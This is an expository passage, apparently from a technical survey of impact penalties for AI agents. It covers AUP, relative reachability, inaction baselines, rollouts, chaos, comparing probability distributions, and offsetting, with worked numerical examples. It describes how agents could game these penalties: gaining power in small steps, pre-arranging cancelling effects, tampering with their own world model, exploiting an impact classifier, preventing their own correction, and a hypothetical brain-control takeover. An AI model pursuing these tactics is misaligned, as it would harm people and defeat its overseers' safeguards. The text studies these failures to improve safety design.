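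This guarantee disappears if the designer treats small changes leniently. If the penalty squares each change, one action that does damage of 1 has a penalty of 1, but ten actions that each do damage of 0.1 have a combined penalty of only 0.1. If the penalty excludes changes below 0.15, the ten actions incur no penalty. The stepwise baseline makes this possible because each comparison starts from a world that already contains the earlier damage.

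AUP's scaling has a similar effect on gains in ability, because it divides each change by the agent's current total ability. One action that multiplies all the agent's attainable values by 100 has a scaled penalty of 99, while ten successive actions that each multiply them by about 1.58 produce the same gain for a total penalty of about 5.8. An agent that gains power gradually therefore incurs a much smaller penalty than one that gains the same power at once. For losses, splitting the change into steps raises the total penalty. These results come only from arithmetic on the AUP formula. Attainable values also have an upper limit, so an agent can gain this much only if it starts with very little.

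### Actions the agent has to finish

Simulating a sudden stop can also exaggerate harm. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that considers a jump but can't include its landing in the rollout. Suppose a delivery robot can jump over a ditch, and the landing takes a second action. In the rollout for the jump, the robot does nothing in mid-air and crashes into a greenhouse, for an impact of 5, although in reality it would land safely.

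With λ at 1, the jump has a penalty of 5. If the penalty counts only losses, the landing adds nothing and doesn't cancel the 5. If the penalty counts all change, the landing adds another 5, because it changes the outcome from a broken greenhouse to an intact one. The robot would incur a total penalty of 5 or 10 for damage that never happens, so it refuses a delivery that earns 4.

The same assumption can hide harm when inaction is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues use the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing soon leads to a crash. An agent that spills coffee in the car avoids the penalty because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Suppose the simulated crash comes five steps after the spill. In a comparison at step 9, the coffee is spilled in both rollouts. In the discounted sum, the rollouts differ only during those five steps, so the spill has about 5% of the weight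 it would have in a parked car.

### Simulating what the agent will really do

Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the future after the agent's action with a different rollout policy, such as the agent's current policy, while still using inaction for the baseline. They propose this as future work and report no tests of it.

The change fixes the penalty for the jump, because the simulated robot now lands. It also makes the penalty count the gas early, at the bleach step, because the rollout for pouring the bleach continues through adding the descaler. But the penalty counts the gas again when the robot is about to add the descaler, because the baseline is still a robot that stops. By the same logic, harm in the tenth step of a plan would count ten times.

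Using the agent's policy in both rollouts does not avoid this. The baseline robot pauses for one step, then pours the bleach and adds the descaler too, so a comparison at step 9 shows gas in both worlds. With γ = 0.99, the discounted sum gives a penalty of about 0.01 for each step, so the robot is barely penalized for gas it was going to release anyway.

Using the agent's policy also makes the definition circular, because the agent needs the penalty to decide which policy is best and needs a policy to calculate the penalty. More than one policy can produce a penalty that supports it. If the delivery robot's current policy includes a good landing, the rollout shows no damage, so the robot jumps and keeps landing well. If its current policy is to flail in mid-air, the rollout shows a broken greenhouse, so the robot never jumps and may never learn to land.

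Ordinary AUP avoids this problem. Turner and colleagues proved that Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, converges on the correct values for their penalty. The proof works because the attainable value of an auxiliary goal depends on the best the agent could do, not on what it actually does. A penalty that uses the current policy changes whenever the policy does, so the proof no longer applies. A designer could alternate between calculating the penalty and improving the policy, but would need a separate argument that this process converges to a safe policy.

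An agent that revises its plans can also benefit from repairs that it never makes. Suppose a robot pours dirty paint water onto a lawn and plans to rinse it off ten steps later. Pouring earns a reward of 3, rinsing loses 1, and the damage without rinsing is 5. The rollout includes the rinse, so the penalty for pouring is zero. Ten steps later, the robot reconsiders and skips the rinse, because doing nothing matches the baseline, has no penalty and avoids losing 1. The lawn dies, and the damage is never penalized. The rollout could include this change of plan, but only if the robot predicted its own later decisions, which depend on later penalties and further rollouts.

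Naiff and Goel consider having the agent choose a whole policy for the next τ steps, which the designer compares with τ steps of inaction. The comparison then covers both the jump and its landing, and the penalty counts the gas once. They point out that the agent can still offset effects within those steps and that the penalty would still miss any impact after them. The second problem is worse for actions late in the period. If τ is 50 and each period starts with a new baseline, an action in step 45 that does damage in step 55 goes unpenalized, even though the delay is only ten steps, because the next period's baseline already includes the damage. A rollout at the end of each period would extend the comparison, but would again need a policy for the steps that follow.

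### After the episode

Researchers usually train agents in episodes and reset the environment after each one. In a real house, nothing resets when the task ends. If the simulation stops at the end of the episode, the penalty misses all later effects, however slowly the weights it gives to future effects decline.

In the AUP grids, this can happen at the last step. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the penalty for that move always equaled the agent's entire remaining ability, regardless of what the move left behind. If a robot's last move both finished the task and sent a vase falling, the vase would add nothing to the penalty.

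A natural remedy is to extend the simulation past the end, where the assumption of inaction is quite accurate because the agent has stopped. The weights on later effects are harder to justify. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues treat γ as the probability that the current task continues for another step. If γ is 0.99, a task has only a 0.00004 chance of lasting 1,000 more steps. This is a good reason to give little weight to rewards that the agent would have to keep working to collect, but not to a dead hedge, because the owner will still be living beside it after the robot has gone.

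Their own method makes the state at the end of the task especially important. They assume the agent will then face another, unknown task, which starts in the state the first one leaves. At every step, the agent receives a bonus based on how well it could do such a task. The bonus has full weight in the final state and a weight of 1 − γ in earlier states, so with γ at 0.99 the final state counts a hundred times as much as any earlier one. If the first task ends with the vase in mid-air, a later task of putting flowers in it will fail, and the agent loses part of its bonus.

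Slow damage can still go unpenalized. Suppose the agent leaves a floor damp and the boards rot after 500 steps, and the possible future tasks involve the boards but not the damp. The rot would affect only tasks that take more than 500 steps, and with γ at 0.99 each of those is worth less than 0.007 to begin with. Krakovna and colleagues also assume a single future task, so damage that interferes only with a second one doesn't reduce the bonus. Their experiments don't test either case, because the side effects in their grids, such as broken vases and boxes stuck against walls, happen immediately.

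## Lengthening the time window: what it catches and what it costs

A longer window catches the hedge's death after 400 steps. If the designer raises γ from 0.99 to 0.9999, the weight on that loss rises from about 0.02 to 0.96, and the robot pulls the weeds by hand at every λ between about 0.53 and 60. That is almost the same range as for a herbicide that kills the hedge at once. A single comparison at step 1,000 would also detect the hedge's death. Either change works for slow, lasting harm that the agent can foresee, such as rotting floorboards.

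A longer window gives less weight to brief harm. A six-step road blockage has a weight of about 0.06 in the discounted sum when γ is 0.99, but 0.0006 when γ is 0.9999. A designer can compensate by adding a second penalty with a short window. The other drawbacks of looking further ahead are harder to avoid.

### Small differences that grow

Weather is chaotic, so tiny differences in its present state grow into large ones. Suppose a robot's movement disturbs the air by one millionth of the difference between two unrelated days' weather, and the disturbance doubles at every step. It reaches about a thousandth after 10 steps and about 1 after 20. From then on, the weather is unrelated to what it would have been if the robot had done nothing, whatever the movement was. Moving more gently helps little, because a disturbance a thousand times smaller takes only ten more steps to reach the same size.

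Weather also affects people. Naiff and Goel give the example of someone who lifts a finger, which changes the weather and delays a conception by seconds. A different child is born, and later history changes.

Over a long window, nearly every action therefore appears to have an enormous impact. For example, a robot can sweep a path, which earns 2 and does no damage, or hose it with a solvent, which earns 4 and does damage of 3 to a pond. With a short window, the robot sweeps whenever λ is above 2/3. If the window extends past step 20, unrelated weather adds 5 to the measured impact of any action.

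| Action | Score, short window | Score, long window |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 2 | 2 − 5λ |
| Use solvent | 4 − 3λ | 4 − 8λ |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

With the long window, the robot never sweeps. It uses the solvent if λ is below 0.5 and does nothing if λ is higher. The stepwise baseline penalizes careful methods even more, because it adds the 5 again for every action. A job done in twenty gentle steps incurs a penalty of 100, compared with 5 for the same job done in one drastic step.

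Lindner and colleagues describe this as a choice between an agent that doesn't act and one that the penalty barely restrains. They add that sensitivity to unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, may be acceptable because an agent rarely needs them. The problem is sensitivity to ordinary actions, such as moving about. Better prediction makes this problem worse, because an agent with a powerful physics engine can trace more of the consequences of each movement. Coarser variables help only partly, since a change in the weather affects them too.

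The designer could end the comparison before step 20, but then it would miss the hedge again.

### Errors in the forecast

An agent's model of the world is never exact, and small errors compound even in systems that aren't chaotic. Suppose a herbicide breaks down by 1% per step, but the agent's model uses a rate of 2%. After 10 steps, the model predicts that 82% remains, when 90% does. After 100 steps, it predicts 13% instead of 37%, and after 400 steps, the true figure is nearly 60 times the prediction.

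When an agent searches all its options for the one with the lowest predicted harm, random forecast errors lead to a systematic underestimate. Suppose it compares 1,000 herbicides that work equally well and all do damage of 8. Each damage forecast has an independent random error, typically 0.1 for one step and growing with the square root of the number of steps. The agent picks the product with the lowest forecast, which will be too low by about 3.2 times the typical error. That product appears to do damage of about 7 with a nine-step forecast, but only about 1.5 with a 400-step forecast. The longer window includes more of the harm, but it also leads the agent to choose a product whose harm it underestimates by more.

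*World Model Science* (2026) similarly suggests that a language-model agent's small early mistake about the state of the world may grow over many steps into a much larger failure, and it sets out to measure this growth. Current agents may not even make the forecasts. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) gave language-model agents a simulator they could consult before acting. Many tended not to use it even when it improved their foresight, and this tendency was stronger in larger or more capable models. A designer who wants long rollouts would probably have to run them automatically.

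### Other people's reactions

People respond to what an agent does, and a long window includes their responses in the agent's impact. Suppose a robot can mend a park bench for a reward of 3. In the third week after the repair, a chess club would start meeting there, changing the tracked foot traffic and wearing down the grass, which amounts to an impact of 5. If each step is a day, a nine-step window ends before the club starts meeting, so the robot mends the bench. With a one-year window and λ = 1, mending it scores 3 − 5 = −2.

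The robot does better if it first puts up a "wet paint" sign. The sign has no impact by itself, because nobody sits on a broken bench. When the robot then mends the bench, the rollout shows it empty for the whole year, for an impact of perhaps 0.5 and a score of 2.5. The park now has a sound bench that nobody uses. With the stepwise baseline, the robot has to discourage people before the repair, because afterwards the club is part of the baseline and the robot gains nothing by discouraging it.

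Excluding people's reactions from the penalty would be a mistake, because some actions cause harm only through those reactions. For example, a robot that sets off a false fire alarm can cause people to crush one another on the stairs.

The mere news that an AI is running can also provoke reactions. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested keeping the AI in a sealed box so that nobody outside could tell whether it was on, and any visible impact would come from its decisions. An early blog post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, proposed running a million separate experiments with such AIs, which might make any single run unremarkable. The problem would then be acute only for the first runs.

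### Comparing probabilities instead of histories

In the same blog post, the AI computes two probability distributions over future worlds, one with its output and one without, and compares them. Lindner and colleagues recommend this as a remedy for chaos. Let p(s | A) be the probability of state s at some later time if the agent carries out its plan A, and p(s | B) the probability if it follows the baseline B. The penalty measures how much the two distributions differ. Both distributions average over every disturbance that doesn't come from the agent, such as gusts of wind and other people's moods.

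Armstrong and Levinstein's voter, who elects Alice after the AI serves her apricots, shows why this helps. Here is the example with illustrative numbers, next to an AI that forges ballots:

| Action | Alice's chance without the AI | With the AI | Gap in probability | Gap between two histories in which the winner differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve apricots | 50% | 50.1% | 0.001 | 1 |
| Forge ballots | 50% | 99% | 0.49 | 1 |

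Comparing single histories can give the breakfast and the fraud the same penalty. Comparing probabilities makes the fraud count 490 times as much.

A simple chaotic system, a pointer on a dial with a circumference of 1, shows what happens over time. At every step, the pointer's distance from the zero mark doubles, ignoring whole turns. The agent nudges the pointer by one millionth at the start. The agent knows only that the starting position lies within a stretch covering 1/1,024 of the dial, with every position in that stretch equally likely.

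| Step | Gap between two single histories | Gap between the two distributions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.00003 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 19 | 0.48 | 0 |

The last column is half the sum of the differences in probability. By step 10, the range of possible positions has doubled ten times and covers the whole dial evenly, with or without the nudge, so the nudge no longer changes the forecast. Meanwhile, the two single histories drift almost as far apart as two points on the dial can be.

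*Causation Beyond Manipulation* makes the same point about the proverbial butterfly. Whether a particular storm occurs can depend on a flap of its wings, but the paper argues that the philosopher Barry Loewer was mistaken to say the flap changes the storm's probability. *Does butterfly affect?* considers a chaotic system with a little random noise at every moment and argues that one flap will typically make no more difference than the noise does. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, notes that chaos makes some predictions impossible for any intelligence that starts with a little uncertainty, though the overall statistics may remain predictable.

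Slow, foreseeable harm still shows up after the averaging. If the herbicide lowers the hedge's chance of being alive at step 500 from 95% to 5%, the gap is 0.9 whatever the weather does. A designer who compares probabilities can therefore use a much longer window. The chess club also shows up if the robot can predict it, and the robot still has its reason for putting up the sign.

### Which difference to measure

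The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the difference between distributions, doesn't work here because it is infinite if one distribution gives zero probability to something the other allows. In Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison, the AI is certainly on in one case and certainly off in the other. They suggested bounded measures instead but didn't settle on one. They also considered comparing only the general shape of the distributions, because a powerful AI would probably concentrate the future on a few outcomes that suit its goal. But they saw that such an AI might thoroughly optimise the world and still produce a distribution with an ordinary shape.

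Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals measures how hard it would be to tell, about fifty years ahead, whether the AI had ever been on. An ideal reasoner receives a growing random share ρ of all the facts about that future. The measure is the smallest ρ at which the evidence is expected to favour one answer by more than ten to one. They call this quantity the penalty R, but a small ρ means the impact is obvious and therefore large, so the designer would have to reverse the quantity before subtracting it.

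Their example is a nineteenth-century Londoner of whom no record remains, and who therefore probably had a very low impact. The example also shows a weakness of late comparisons, because if someone had murdered that Londoner, the murder might be equally undetectable today.

### Whose probabilities?

The probabilities come from the agent's own predictor, so the penalty covers only effects that the agent can predict. Armstrong and Levinstein saw this as an advantage, because the penalty then ignores small accidental effects but still counts large deliberate ones. But some large effects are neither deliberate nor predicted. The agent that drained the village wells might not know that its pumps affect them. It would then forecast full wells in both cases, and the penalty would be zero even if the designer had added the wells to the tracked variables.

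A better predictor catches the wells but brings back some of the chaos problem. Suppose the election is otherwise tied, and the voter wakes up cheerful or grumpy with equal probability. If the AI serves apricots, she votes for Alice when cheerful and Bob when grumpy. If the AI is off, she eats toast and votes the other way. An AI that doesn't know her mood gives Alice a 50% chance of winning whether or not it serves apricots, so the gap is zero. If it does know her mood, it can predict that the apricots will change her vote, so the gap is 1.

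In general, for a fixed action, more information can raise the average gap but never lower it, because shifts in opposite directions no longer cancel out. An AI whose task is to serve apricots therefore has a reason not to ask the voter how she slept. Designers would rather have an agent investigate the consequences of its actions, but this penalty can discourage that.

Naiff and Goel see a more direct danger, which is that the agent may alter its world model until the model predicts a low impact. Although an agent with a false model plans badly, it can still do its task if it falsifies only the parts of the model that the task doesn't depend on. A robot that removes weeds, for example, needs accurate beliefs about weeds but can work just as well with false beliefs about hedges.

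The designer could compute the penalty with a separate predictor that the agent can't modify. In a related design suggested by Naiff and Goel, the agent first learns a world model, and the designer then trains a separate classifier on people's ratings of how much impact various outcomes have, so that learning about impact doesn't change the world model. Naiff and Goel warn that the agent may learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. They also found very little low-impact research on imperfect world models or tampering, although they considered both as important as the choice of baseline.

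### What researchers have built since 2021

Lindner and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, as far as they knew, nobody had turned the comparison of probabilities into a working impact penalty. No direct implementation seems to have appeared since. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) builds an agent that imagines the consequences of its actions, but it still compares them with the stepwise inaction state. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes existing impact measures as limited to fairly simple settings such as grid worlds, because they require the agent to observe the state of the world, which advanced agents can only do in part.

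A definition from insurance has a similar form. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes pricing an agent's actions by their risk. Under its definition, an action has a side effect if it changes the probabilities of the next external state, compared with doing nothing, and the agent can't freely and immediately reverse the change. "External" covers only components that a contract lists, such as ledgers and databases. The definition avoids chaos by covering only the next step instead of a long time window. It is meant for setting prices rather than training agents.

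The closest working method has a different purpose. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted to stop agents from exploiting a flawed reward. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the flawed reward and the true one tend to rise and fall together. They then penalize the agent for visiting states and taking actions at different rates from the base policy. Their measure, the χ² divergence, is the average over the agent's own visits of

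(agent's rate ÷ base policy's rate) − 1

If automated cars block a motorway ramp half the time and human drivers do 1% of the time, the divergence is about 24, and it is zero if the rates are equal. A neural network estimates the ratio from simulated runs.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared this with the more common penalty on differences in the agent's choice of action. The table shows the true reward at the best weight they tried for each penalty. The agents in the middle three rows never received this reward.

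| Agent | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic control | Blood glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Penalty on choice of action | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Penalty on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The glucose task is an example of slow harm. Its flawed reward gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes nearly the same actions as the base policy, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the states the policy visits captures that drift.

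These results suggest that comparing distributions is practical and can detect effects that build up gradually. They don't test it as an impact penalty, because the reference is competent behaviour rather than inaction. The method also learns the visiting rates from runs that actually happen. That is fine in a simulator, but in a real garden the hedge would have to die several times for the method to learn those rates.

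### Deciding how far ahead to look

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) offers a way to derive the length of the window from how soon people will correct the agent. In its setup, an assistant can see the state of the world but knows only a probability distribution over possible rewards. At some random time, a human reveals the true reward, and from then on the assistant pursues it as well as possible. The problem is how the assistant should act until then.

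Turner and colleagues prove that the best policy balances two quantities, the average reward it collects before the correction and its ability at the moment of correction to achieve whatever the true reward turns out to be. If the correction comes with a fixed probability p at every step, the assistant can simply maximise

(1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · V̄(s)

with a discount factor of (1 − p) · γ. R̄(s) is the reward of state s averaged over the possible true rewards, and V̄(s) is the average of how well the assistant could do at each of them from s. An equivalent version looks like an impact penalty. It subtracts the loss in V̄ compared with a baseline, and the weight λ is p/(1 − p). The weight is therefore about 0.01 if the designer expects to correct the agent after 100 steps on average, and about 0.11 if after ten.

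With p at 0.01 and γ at 0.996, the discount factor is about 0.986, but the agent still counts some effects beyond the correction, because V̄ is computed from each state with the original γ. The delay that matters most is the time until the damage becomes unavoidable. Suppose the herbicide kills the hedge at step 400, and the robot can dig it out of the soil until step 50. If p is 0.1, the correction has a 99.5% chance of coming in time, so the herbicide does little expected harm. If p is 0.01, the chance is only 39%, and the designer has good reason to penalize the herbicide from the start. The loss still has a weight of only about 0.2, since γ discounts it over 400 steps.

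V̄ is an average over chance events, so unpredictable weather has little effect on it. It still depends on an accurate model of what the assistant can do.

To test the criterion, Turner and colleagues corrected AUP agents at step 10 in the crate and person grids. They scored each agent by adding the reward it earned before the correction to the best value attainable after it, then compared the scores with those of agents trained without a penalty. Under the designer's intended reward, AUP scored 472 points higher in the crate grid and 495 higher in the person grid. For scale, losing 2 points at every step forever adds up to 500 with their discount factor γ. When the true reward was the exact opposite of the intended one, AUP scored only 2 points lower in the crate grid and 20 lower in the person grid. With 1,000 random rewards, AUP did better on 78% in the crate grid but on only 49% in the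 person grid, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

They didn't prove that AUP solves their model. The designer also still has to supply the distribution over possible rewards, and if none of those rewards involves hedges, the assistant has no reason to protect the hedges. Nor does the model give the assistant a reason to protect anything if no correction is expected. As the expected wait for a correction grows without limit, the assistant does best by maximising R̄ and gains nothing by keeping its options open.

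In the model, the human reveals the whole reward at once, at a time that doesn't depend on the assistant's actions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that a real agent might prevent its own correction to pursue its present goal, or travel so far that people can't easily reach it. Slow harm makes the assumption about timing less realistic even if the agent doesn't resist. The hedge's owner will probably correct the robot when the leaves turn brown, so the delay that hides the damage from the penalty also postpones the correction, quite possibly past step 50.

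## Offsetting: cancelling one effect with another

Even when a penalty tracks the right variables for long enough, an agent can keep it low by cancelling one effect with another. The agent can undo an effect later, arrange in advance for something to cancel it, or balance harm in one place against a gain elsewhere. Designers often want this, for example when a robot mops up water it spilled. But the same incentive can lead an agent to undo the result it was built to produce.

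Naiff and Goel give two reasons an agent might have a penalized effect left to undo. It may have acted before it took impact into account, or another incentive may have outweighed the penalty. The second is the usual case, since nearly every useful task changes something.

### Saving a vase and putting it back

Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid in which a conveyor belt carries a vase towards the end of the belt, where it will break. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt and loses no reward by moving around. The episode lasts 20 steps. The designer wants the agent to take the vase off and leave it alone. With the initial inaction baseline, however, the vase soon breaks in the world used for comparison, so an intact vase counts as an impact at every later step.

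Suppose this impact costs 2 points a step, and 18 steps remain after the rescue.

| Behaviour | Reward | Total penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the vase on the belt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Save the vase and keep it safe | 50 | 36 | 14 |
| Save the vase, then put it back after two steps | 50 | about 4 | about 46 |

Changing the weight λ doesn't help. Once the agent has collected the 50 points, it loses nothing by putting the vase back, so even a tiny penalty gives it a reason to do so. Raising the weight makes the problem worse at first, because above about 2.8 points a step, saving the vase permanently scores less than doing nothing, while saving it and then breaking it still scores more, up to about 25 points a step.

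The blog post *Worrying about the Vase* traces the problem to the symmetry of distance. The distance between a world with a whole vase and a world with a broken one is the same in both directions, so a distance penalty penalizes preventing the break as much as causing it.

A commenter on another blog post, *overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, considers a case with much higher stakes, in which an agent deflects an asteroid. In the baseline, the asteroid hits and human activity ends. Everything people do after the rescue therefore departs from the baseline, which gives the agent a reason to undo the rescue.

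### Which penalties led to offsetting

Krakovna and colleagues tested the vase grid with tabular Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, with random exploration falling to zero over the first 9,000. The results are averages over 20 random seeds. The baseline states came from a perfect model of the grid.

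The agent without a penalty scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is offsetting. Every penalty with the starting-state or stepwise inaction baseline also did well. With the initial inaction baseline, the outcome depended on the deviation measure:

| Deviation measure | With discounting | Without discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of reaching the baseline | put the vase back | kept it safe |
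| Relative reachability, losses only | put the vase back | kept it safe |
| Relative reachability, all change | put the vase back | put the vase back |
| Attainable utility, losses only | mixed | not tested |
| Attainable utility, all change | put the vase back | not tested |

These are the results at the best of the eight weights, so for the penalties that scored zero, none of the weights produced the desired behaviour. The researchers thought the result was mixed probably because the learning algorithm did not converge.

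The successes in the right-hand column come from counting only irreversible losses. After the rescue, the agent can still put the vase back and let it break, so every outcome available in the baseline is still available and the rescue has no penalty to offset. But with a discount factor of 0.99, if breaking the vase would take three steps, the reachability of "vase broken" is 0.97 instead of 1. The loss is only 0.03, but it recurs at every step, and the agent can eliminate it without giving anything up. Counting all change adds a larger penalty, because "vase whole" is now reachable and isn't in the baseline.

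This works for a more general reason. In a deterministic environment, if the agent can no longer reach some state, it can't reach that state from anywhere it goes later either, so it can't lower this penalty by trying to undo an irreversible loss. However, the penalty ignores all reversible harm, such as a blocked ramp that the robot could clear but doesn't.

Turner and colleagues wanted to rule out behaviour like building a car and immediately taking it apart, and they found the same pattern in their own version of the grid. Only the two agents with the initial inaction baseline put the vase back, one using relative reachability and the other AUP. The agent without a penalty passed in both studies, so the penalty caused the harm in these grids.

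The starting-state baseline passed because the vase was whole at the start, so saving it kept the world close to the baseline. This baseline can still encourage offsetting in other tasks. If the task were to paint a white door blue, it would penalize the agent for the blue door at every step, giving the agent a reason to collect its reward and then paint the door white again.

### Arranging the cancellation in advance

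The stepwise inaction baseline penalizes the rescue only once, so it removes the agent's reason to put the vase back. But it also removes the reason to clean up after an action, and it doesn't stop an agent from choosing a rescue that will undo itself.

Suppose the vase would break on the belt in step 4, and the robot can move it to either of two shelves. One shelf is level, and the other slopes, so the vase will roll off it and break in step 7. The penalty uses the stepwise baseline, compares inaction rollouts at step 9, and subtracts 20 points if the vase's condition differs between them.

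| Action | Vase at step 9 | Vase at step 9 in the baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | broken | broken | 0 |
| Move it to the level shelf | whole | broken | 50 − 20 = 30 |
| Move it to the sloping shelf | broken | broken | 50 |

The robot chooses the sloping shelf. A discounted sum over the whole future gives nearly the same result, because the two worlds differ only from step 4 to step 7. With γ at 0.99, the scores are about 31 for the level shelf and 49 for the sloping one. A longer window doesn't help either, since the vase stays broken in both worlds.

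If both shelves are level, the robot can tilt one first. Tilting an empty shelf doesn't change what happens to the vase, so the robot isn't penalized for it, or for moving the vase there afterwards. The "wet paint" sign on the park bench worked the same way, by preventing the consequences of the repair before the robot repaired the bench. The equivalent for the asteroid would be deflecting it onto an orbit that misses the Earth this year and hits it next year.

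The vase grids had nothing like a sloping shelf, so the good results with the stepwise baseline provide no evidence about this kind of offsetting. Counting only irreversible losses would remove the incentive to offset here too, because the level shelf would no longer be penalized.

### Net and gross totals

When a penalty combines several changes into one number, a gain in one place may cancel a loss in another. Suppose an agent lowers one tracked variable by 5, and can also raise a second one by 5. Whether it benefits from doing so depends on how the designer adds up the changes:

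| Total | One change of −5 | Changes of −5 and +5 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the signed sum | 5 | 0 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 5 | 10 |
| Largest absolute change | 5 | 5 |
| Sum of losses only | 5 | 5 |

A signed sum rewards the agent for finding a compensating gain. Summing absolute changes, as AUP and Overman and Bayati's method both do, adds the gain to the penalty instead. The gain doesn't affect the penalty under the other two rules, but the largest-change rule lets the agent alter any number of other variables by up to 5 without increasing the penalty.

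A gross total also discourages compensation that people want. If an agent destroys some homes to build a road, building new ones for the residents counts as a further change and raises the penalty.

Designers have a reason to use a net total if they want to encourage good side effects, such as the carbon capture that Lindner and colleagues wanted from their chemical plant. But suppose the plant's designer credits 1 point for each tonne of captured carbon and deducts 2 for each tonne of toxic waste, though each tonne of waste actually does 10 points of harm. The agent can then capture two tonnes of carbon and release one tonne of waste, for a measured impact of zero and a true loss of 8 points. The trade might be acceptable if the weights were correct, but when they are wrong, an agent that searches all its options will look for the gain the designer has overvalued most and the harm the designer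 has undervalued most.

Penalizing the gross total of effects still allows some trades. The blog post *low impact versus low side effects* considers an AI that should bring about a world without cancer and without terrible side effects. If the AI can't fully achieve this, it has to choose between different ways of falling short. In the post's deliberately trivial example, an AI gets closer to the desired world overall by taking control of everyone's brains, though this moves a few variables further away. Suppose a hundred variables are each 1 unit away from the baseline, and the takeover moves two of them to 10 units away but restores the other 98. The sum of absolute differences falls from 100 to 20.

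### Cancellation inside one variable

A variable may itself be a net total. If the designer tracks the number of trees in a region, an agent can fell one forest and plant another without changing the count. Taking absolute values makes no difference, because the gain and the loss have already cancelled in the count.

Offsetting would make the destructive road attractive again. Plan A, through the wood and the village, had a task reward of 10 and a tracked impact of 8. Suppose the designer now tracks the water table, which rules out the drained cutting, and measures woodland by the number of trees and housing by the number of homes. The agent can add a plantation and a housing estate on waste ground elsewhere, which takes 3 points off its reward. Both counts return to their baseline values, so the combined plan scores 7 at every weight λ. Plan B, the safe road, scores 6 − λ, which is always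 lower.

The designer can count trees and homes separately for each place. The old wood and the new plantation are then different variables, so with a gross total the combined plan has an impact of 16, and the agent builds the safe road when λ is between 4/7 and 6. But if the agent fells ancient oaks and plants the same number of saplings on the same ground, the local count still doesn't change. Splitting the count by age and species would catch this. Each further split makes cancellation harder, but it also adds more small changes to the penalty, until routine forestry is scored as a large impact.

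The same problem can arise with human lives. Suppose a medical AI cures 1,000 patients who die in the baseline, and the penalty tracks only the number of people alive. If 1,000 other people then died, the measured impact would return to zero.

Measures of ability can also miss a substitution. Krakovna and colleagues considered penalizing a loss of empowerment, which is an agent's control over its environment, measured roughly by how many different future states it can reliably bring about. If one state becomes unreachable and another becomes reachable, empowerment may stay the same. Their example is an agent that swaps the sushi on a conveyor belt for a vase. Relative reachability avoids this particular cancellation because it checks each state separately and adds up only the losses.

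### Harm that the agent undoes before the end

The changes can also come at different times. In *All's Well That Ends Well*, Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022) proposed distance-impact penalties, which are based on a measure of distance between states. They proved that the size of the penalty depends only on the agent's final impact.

A short derivation shows how a penalty can have this property. Let d(t) be the distance from the baseline after t steps, and let the penalty for the next step be γ · d(t+1) − d(t). The penalty is positive when the agent moves away from the baseline and negative when it returns. Adding up T steps with the usual discounting gives

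[γd(1) − d(0)] + γ[γd(2) − d(1)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γd(T) − d(T−1)] = γ^T · d(T) − d(0)

Every distance except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. The starting distance d(0) is normally zero, which leaves only the discounted final distance.

For example, suppose a robot dumps rubble on a wheelchair ramp, which counts as a distance of 5, and clears it two steps later. With γ at 0.9, the penalties are as follows:

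| Step | Distance before | Distance after | Penalty | Discounted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: block the ramp | 0 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2: leave it blocked | 5 | 5 | −0.5 | −0.45 |
| 3: clear the ramp | 5 | 0 | −5 | −4.05 |
| Total | | | | 0 |

This is ideal for a robot that moves a chair to clean under it and then puts it back. It is less suitable when a robot blocks the ramp, because the penalty would count harm to a resident in the meantime only if that harm affected the final distance. The robot could block the ramp for six steps or six months without penalty if it cleared the ramp before the end.

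The penalty doesn't prevent unwanted offsetting either. If d measures distance from the initial inaction baseline, the agent that saved the vase still has a reason to break it, and it can wait until just before the episode ends to do so.

The factor γ^T creates another problem when the agent can choose when to finish. With γ at 0.99, final damage has a weight of 0.82 after 20 steps but only 0.018 after 400, so an agent that has already collected its reward can lower the penalty by prolonging the episode. If the task never ends and the distance is bounded, the total penalty approaches zero for every policy and does not affect which policy is best.

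Griffin and colleagues report that their penalties prevented side effects in a range of grid worlds while letting agents complete their tasks. The penalties also work directly with model-free algorithms, which learn without a model of the environment. These are advantages when the concern is the state the agent leaves behind.

A gross total over time has the opposite fault of giving the agent a reason not to repair damage it has done. If the penalty adds up the size of every change in distance, without discounting, the agent receives a penalty of 10 for blocking the ramp and then clearing it, but only 5 for blocking it and leaving the rubble there.

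### Which effects the agent should undo

Lindner and colleagues tried to separate wanted from unwanted offsetting. In their example of wanted offsetting, a household robot leaving for the shop closes the front door behind it so that the wind doesn't break a vase.

They propose asking whether the effect is a consequence of completing the task or only a means to it. The open door is a means of getting to the shop, so the robot should close it. The intact vase beside the conveyor belt is a consequence of completing the rescue, so the robot should leave it alone. Designers usually reward a sign that the task is complete, such as the vase leaving the belt, but not the consequences, even though these are often the reason for the task. When the penalty then counts the consequences as impact, the reward does not counteract it.

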